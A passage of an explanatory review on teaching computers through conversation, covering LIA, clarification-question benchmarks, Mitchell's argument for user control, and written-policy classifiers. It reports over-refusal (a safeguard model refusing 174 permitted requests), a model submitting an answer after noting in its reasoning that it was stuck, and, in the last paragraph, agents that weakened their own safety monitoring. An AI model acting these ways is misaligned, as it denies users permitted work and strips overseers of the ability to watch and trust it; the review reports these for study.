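A more basic problem is that LiD computes its reward from 50 labeled examples held out for each task. The program needs these labels during every new conversation, not only while learning its strategy, because the last reward is part of the situation that determines the next question. The professor who wants to catch postdoc inquiries would have to label 50 emails before the first question, five times as many as LNL needs, and could instead train a classifier on those labels. A version that leaves the reward out of the situation wouldn't need labels during new conversations, but the paper doesn't test one.

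### Language models that ask questions

LiD builds its questions from fixed templates such as "Did you mean", but a language model can word its own. Srivastava's group tested how much a model learns by asking such questions. In *INTERACT*, Kendapadi, Zaman and colleagues (2024) gave a "teacher" model a document, such as a recent news article or movie plot, and let a "student" model ask about it for five rounds. The student took a nine-question quiz after each round.

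Asking questions helped a great deal, but a prepared lesson helped more. Averaged over the text domains, GPT-4o-mini started at 47.9% and reached 73.7% through questions alone. It scored 78.8% with only a written lesson, and five rounds of questions after the lesson added 2.4 points. Without a lesson, all seven student models ended below the lesson-only score. A stronger teacher made little difference, which suggests that the students' questions were the limiting factor. These results favor teaching a classifier with an explanation first, then using questions to fill the gaps. However, the students were learning facts, and the teachers were models with access to the source text, so they avoided the mistakes that human teachers made in the shape tasks.

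The students in INTERACT also had no choice about whether to ask. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, tested how models make that decision on 300 programming and database tasks. They removed or obscured three to five necessary pieces of information in each task. One task asked for a count of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". The models could ask a simulated person, who answered only questions about the missing information.

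Leading models of early 2026 did badly when they had to ask for missing information. With all the information supplied, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.7% of the database tasks within three attempts, and GPT-5.4 solved 86.0%. When they had to ask for part of it, the figures fell to 39.3% and 17.3%. GPT-5.4 seldom detected that anything was missing. Claude sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck, then submitted an answer anyway.

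As with LiD, rewarding good questions helped. Trinh and colleagues trained a smaller model with a reward of 0.3 for each question about a real gap, a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question, and a final reward for the share of gaps it had found. The model asked better questions and solved more tasks. Training on either database or programming tasks also improved its questions on the other type.

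Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, used a reward even closer to LiD's. It measured how much the user's reply raised the probability of the correct answer, according to a fixed copy of the model. A second reward taught the model to ask when a question was ambiguous and to answer directly when it was clear. On questions about financial tables, the model never asked for clarification before this training, and afterward it asked in 87% of the ambiguous cases and 26% of the clear ones. Unlike LiD, the method needs correct answers only during training, so a new user would not have to supply any. But GPT-4o played the user in these experiments, with the intended question written into its prompt, and real users may not know what they want so exactly.

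## Mitchell's case for giving users control through conversation

When the professor describes postdoc inquiries to an email program, the program's behavior changes although the professor has written no code. Arabshahi, Mazaitis and colleagues, in *Conversational Learning*, build a general argument on this possibility. Mitchell is one of the five authors. The paper carries no date, but it cites a preprint from June 2020, so it comes from mid-2020 or later. The argument has four steps:

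1. Fewer than 1% of people can program new abilities into their phones or computers. Everyone else has to accept the abilities that the manufacturer put there.
2. Nearly everyone can instruct another person in ordinary language.
3. A computer that learned from such instruction would therefore let about 99% of users change what it does.
4. If the computer could also explain what its user had taught it, the user could find mistakes and correct them.

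Arabshahi and colleagues add that workers' ability to modify their "computer teammates" might affect whether AI replaces or augments them.

The paper is about programming and customizing computers, not AI safety, though some of Mitchell's talks come close to that subject. In his slides *Raising a Computer*, hosted by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, he recommends raising computers over many years "with some human guidance", which is meant to help the computer learn. In a February 2026 talk, *The History of Machine Learning with Tom Mitchell*, he recounted the old philosophical point that people generalize from examples out of habit, without proof. He told Smith (2026), in *Demystifying Machine Learning with Tom Mitchell*, that the same is true of machines. This is a good reason to check what a machine has learned, but in the interview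 Mitchell treats it as a question whose answer could lead to better algorithms.

Applying the argument to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, is therefore an inference and not Mitchell's own position. It is a natural inference, since people could more easily keep a system doing what they want if they could instruct, inspect and correct it. But the inference depends on the system obeying, which step 3 assumes.

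### How LIA learns a new command

LIA (Learning by Instruction Agent) is the group's main example of a system that users can teach. *Instructable Intelligent Personal Agent* (Azaria, Krishnamurthy and Mitchell, 2016) presented the first version, which handled email through typed commands. This version started with 45 built-in functions, such as sending an email or filling in one of its fields, and a semantic parser that turned commands into combinations of these functions.

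In the paper's sample conversation, a user types "forward charlie", which LIA doesn't understand. The parser outputs `unknownCommand`, which starts a lesson. LIA asks what it should do first, and the user lists the steps: create a new email, set the recipient to Charlie's address, copy the subject and body of the current email, and send it. LIA carries out the steps during the lesson, so the user sees some mistakes immediately. The user had at first forgotten to create a new email, and LIA pointed out that there was none to fill in.

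LIA then joins the steps into one logical form and looks for parts of it that could vary. The parser already has a meaning for "charlie", and that meaning appears inside the stored procedure. LIA replaces it with a variable:

forward(x) = create an email; set its recipient to x's address; copy the subject and body; send it

LIA adds this meaning of "forward" to its lexicon and retrains the parser. If the user later asks it to forward an email to Bob, it runs the same procedure with Bob in place of x.

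The 2016 version could learn only sequences of steps. A later one, for Android phones, can also learn conditional instructions, such as telling the user's spouse whenever a Saturday meeting appears in the calendar. Both are limited to what their built-in functions can access. If nobody has connected LIA to a university's course system, a user can't teach it to register for a course by breaking the task into smaller steps.

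### What the user study found

Azaria and colleagues tested LIA with 123 crowdworkers. After a training phase, each worker received 12 emails with requests such as forwarding a message or telling someone that the sender was on the way. Workers could fulfill every request with LIA's built-in commands, so any teaching was voluntary.

*Conversational Learning* summarizes its results as a 39% reduction in effort, with only half of the users finishing every task. Both figures are somewhat generous. Only 50 of the 123 users, or 41%, finished them all. The 39% is an estimate for those 50, since the study had no comparison group that worked without teaching. Azaria and colleagues counted the steps that taught commands had replaced, about 52 per user, and multiplied by 14 seconds, the average time per command. They divided the resulting saving of 12 minutes and 8 seconds by the 30 minutes and 28 seconds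 that users actually spent. If the estimate is right, the users would have needed about 42 and a half minutes without teaching, so they saved about 28% of that time.

The study gives some support to the idea that people who can't program can teach. Of the 50 who finished, 46 taught LIA commands and reused them. Programming experience barely correlated (0.1) with how much users gained from teaching. The six who reported no programming knowledge saved about 43 steps each, not far below the average.

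However, users whose commands LIA could not carry out were more likely to drop out early, so these results overrepresent people for whom the system worked. Most of the taught commands were also simple ones for replying and forwarding, which is far from 99% of users programming their computers. *Conversational Learning* gives no source for its claim that 1% of people can program, although the argument would work as well if the figure were 5%.

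LIA failed to understand 15.4% of all commands, and another 5.4% caused an error when it ran them. Users knew about those failures, but sometimes LIA did the wrong thing without warning. A few users wrote "set a as b" when they wanted a to take b's value, and LIA changed b. Users need a way to tell the system what it got wrong in such cases.

### Learning from corrections

In *Learning to Learn Semantic Parsers from Natural Language Supervision*, Labutov, Yang and Mitchell (2018) developed a method that trains a semantic parser from users' corrections, for example "no, what I really meant was before his job, not after". People usually give this kind of correction when they have been misunderstood, but most earlier training methods could not use it. They needed either the right logical form, which only a specialist can write, or the right answer to the question, which the person asking doesn't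 have.

The method trains two parsers. The task parser reads only the original question, and the feedback parser reads the question together with the correction. For each candidate logical form y, the method multiplies their probabilities:

P(y | question, correction) ∝ P_task(y) × P_feedback(y)

The system rules out the reading that the user has just rejected, picks the remaining reading with the highest product of the two parsers' probabilities, and trains both parsers toward it. Suppose two readings remain. The task parser gives them probabilities of 0.2 and 0.3, and the feedback parser gives them 0.7 and 0.1. The products are 0.14 and 0.03, so both parsers learn from the first reading, although the task parser alone would have chosen the second. With practice, the task parser should get similar questions right without a correction.

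Labutov and colleagues tested this on questions about emails and people's biographies. They showed crowdworkers questions with mistaken interpretations and collected 4,321 corrections. Both parsers started from 300 questions with correct logical forms. The method then learned from up to 1,700 more questions that had only corrections. It parsed new questions more accurately than versions that ignored the corrections, and its advantage grew with more of them. Training only on the fact that the first interpretation was wrong helped much less than using the content of the correction.

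The workers corrected misreadings of questions they had not asked, one at a time and outside any real conversation. Each correction had to fit in a single message. The experiment shows that a parser can learn from corrections once someone has noticed the mistake. LIA's users could notice when it changed the wrong field, but a mistake in a standing rule may not show until much later.

### Instructions that leave out the purpose

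A rule can also go wrong when the computer understands every word. Arabshahi and colleagues give the example of a user who tells a phone, "whenever it snows at night, wake me up 30 minutes earlier". A phone that follows these words exactly will wake the user early even on a Sunday with light snow. The user probably wants to get to work on time despite slow traffic, in which case the rule should apply only on workdays when there is enough snow to slow traffic.

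A human assistant would probably fill in the missing conditions, because both people know about commuting and each can assume that the other does. In *Framing the Problem of Interactive Task Learning*, Mitchell, Garrod and colleagues call this common ground, meaning facts that the teacher and the learner both know and that each knows the other knows. They concede that there is no foolproof way to infer what it contains, and they point out that people cannot put all their knowledge into words, such as how they recognize their own mother. Step 2 of the argument is therefore too optimistic. Nearly everyone can give instructions, but they rely on a listener who shares most of their background.

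*Conversational Learning* offers several ways around the problem. The user can give a reason, such as "because I want to get to work on time", and the computer can check whether the action serves that goal. This works only if the computer knows that snow slows traffic and that people don't commute on their days off. Much of the research that Arabshahi and colleagues called for in 2020 aimed to give computers this kind of common sense, and language models now have a great deal of it.

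Otherwise the computer can ask. The authors cite an experiment in which a system acquired knowledge twice as fast when it could take the initiative in the conversation. But to ask about the snow, the phone has to detect that something is missing from an instruction it could carry out as it stands. The authors call this an unsolved problem, and the leading models of early 2026 still often failed to ask when a task lacked necessary information.

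The user can also demonstrate part of the task, such as by opening the weather app and pointing to the current conditions. Demonstration helps show what a word refers to. Users may explain "hot" to a phone as "when I'm sweating", which it can't detect, but if they have to point to something in an app, they will choose the temperature. Demonstration helps least with the snow alarm, because showing the phone where to find the weather doesn't explain why the user wants to get up earlier.

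### Inspecting and changing what the system learned

Step 4 would let the user find and change the faulty alarm rule. Arabshahi and colleagues present this as a requirement for future systems, not as something LIA could already do. They describe a user who has taught the phone to tell their mother things by email and now wants it to tell their brother things by text. To do this, the phone may have to find and change several procedures, then remember the preference for later lessons. LIA's memory could in principle record when and in which conversation it learned a fact, which would help a user trace a mistake.

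LIA's procedures suit this kind of inspection because they are logical forms. Someone who understands the notation can read the steps and remove one, and a program can translate them back into English for everyone else. Labutov and colleagues used this kind of translation to generate their "did you mean" messages.

The classifiers from 2017 to 2019 are harder to inspect, because their predictions also depend on learned weights. Labutov's slides for a talk on the work, *Teaching Machines like we Teach People*, show the sentence "Emails from my boss are usually important" becoming a test of whether the sender is the boss. A user can read the test and confirm that it is correct, but if the classifier gives the test a small weight, it may still classify an email from the boss as unimportant. With LNL, the classifier may even count the boss's name as evidence against importance if the few labeled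 emails from the boss happen to be lunch invitations that the user marked as unimportant. In LNQ, too, other evidence can outweigh the advice.

This is partly a strength, because teachers make mistakes and a classifier that can outweigh bad advice will often be more accurate. But it also means that users influence the result without fully controlling it. To give them full control, the system would have to show them when it is overriding their advice and let them insist that it follow the advice anyway.

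A program that followed instructions perfectly would also cause problems. Suppose the professor tells it to delete every inquiry that doesn't mention the professor's research, to get rid of mass mailings. The program might follow the rule exactly and delete a message from an excellent candidate who put all the details in the attached CV. Being able to inspect the rule would help only if the professor suspected a problem with it.

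Azaria and colleagues hoped that millions of users would together teach LIA a large set of commands. If those commands were shared, a stranger's lesson could change what a user's own phone does. The researchers recognized that some commands would be personal or confusing and that others might be malicious, so someone would have to decide which ones every user should get.

The same question applies to the suggestion about jobs, for which *Conversational Learning* gives no evidence. A worker who teaches an assistant to handle routine requests may get more done, but the employer may then need fewer workers. Much depends on who is allowed to change the assistant's instructions and who keeps the procedures when the worker leaves, which the paper doesn't discuss. In March 2025 Technical.ly reported Mitchell's view that white-collar jobs held by college graduates might be the most vulnerable to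 disruption by AI.

### Written policies and language models in 2026

People now instruct language models in ordinary language every day, so the ability hoped for in *Conversational Learning* is widely available. For classifiers, the closest successor to the idea is a model that applies a written policy. OpenAI announced two such models in October 2025 in *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*. The user supplies a policy and a text, and the model gives its judgment and reasoning. For example, a gaming forum could write its own policy against posts about cheating and revise it at any time without retraining the model. OpenAI contrasts this with ordinary safety classifiers, which aren't given the policy and have to learn it from thousands of labeled examples.

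A written policy is easier to inspect than LNL's logical forms and weights because it is in the user's own language. But the policy gives the user control only if the model follows it. OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can be more accurate than gpt-oss-safeguard.

Short, plain rules seem to work well. In *Same Operation, Different Permission*, Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether models respect permission by keeping an action the same and changing only the evidence that someone had authorized it. A customer service agent might be allowed to issue a refund until a manager withdraws that authority. Gpt-oss-safeguard judged all 160 ordinary-language test cases correctly. On 1,215 cases with policies in formal access-control languages, its accuracy fell to 84.2%, mostly because it refused 174 of the 767 requests that the policies allowed.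 Qwen3.5-27B, a general-purpose model, got 99.1% of the same cases right, so models of 2026 could handle the formal policies.

Long policies are much harder. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could read a conversation and list every rule it broke. The first level of policies had about 16 independent rules, the second added exceptions and conditions, and the third restated the policy in invented terms that the model had to learn from the text. The table shows how often models found exactly the right set of rules.

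| Model | How it read the policy | Independent rules | With exceptions and conditions | With invented terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | One rule at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | Whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | One rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

This is a strict measure, since one missed rule makes the whole answer wrong. Language models wrote both the policies and the answer key, and experts checked only a sample, so some apparent failures may be errors in the key. The newest models of late 2026 may do better. But exceptions clearly cause trouble. Gpt-oss-safeguard could often apply them when it judged one rule at a time and was given the relevant parts of the policy, but almost never when it had to work through the whole policy.

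The professor's description of postdoc inquiries is closer to the short, plain rules. But over months of use, a person adds exceptions, such as the one about texting a brother, and their instructions become more like the harder policies. A system could reduce the problem by finding the rules relevant to each email and checking each one separately.

Results also depend on the subject. In *SafePro* (2026), the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model, using a custom policy, detected only 50.5% of unsafe instructions to AI agents doing professional work. A model with fixed safety categories detected 10.9%, so the written policy was a large improvement. But gpt-oss-safeguard probably lacked the professional knowledge to see why some instructions were dangerous.

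Agents, which act on instructions instead of only judging a text, can also interpret an instruction more broadly than the user meant. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had treated routine coding instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).
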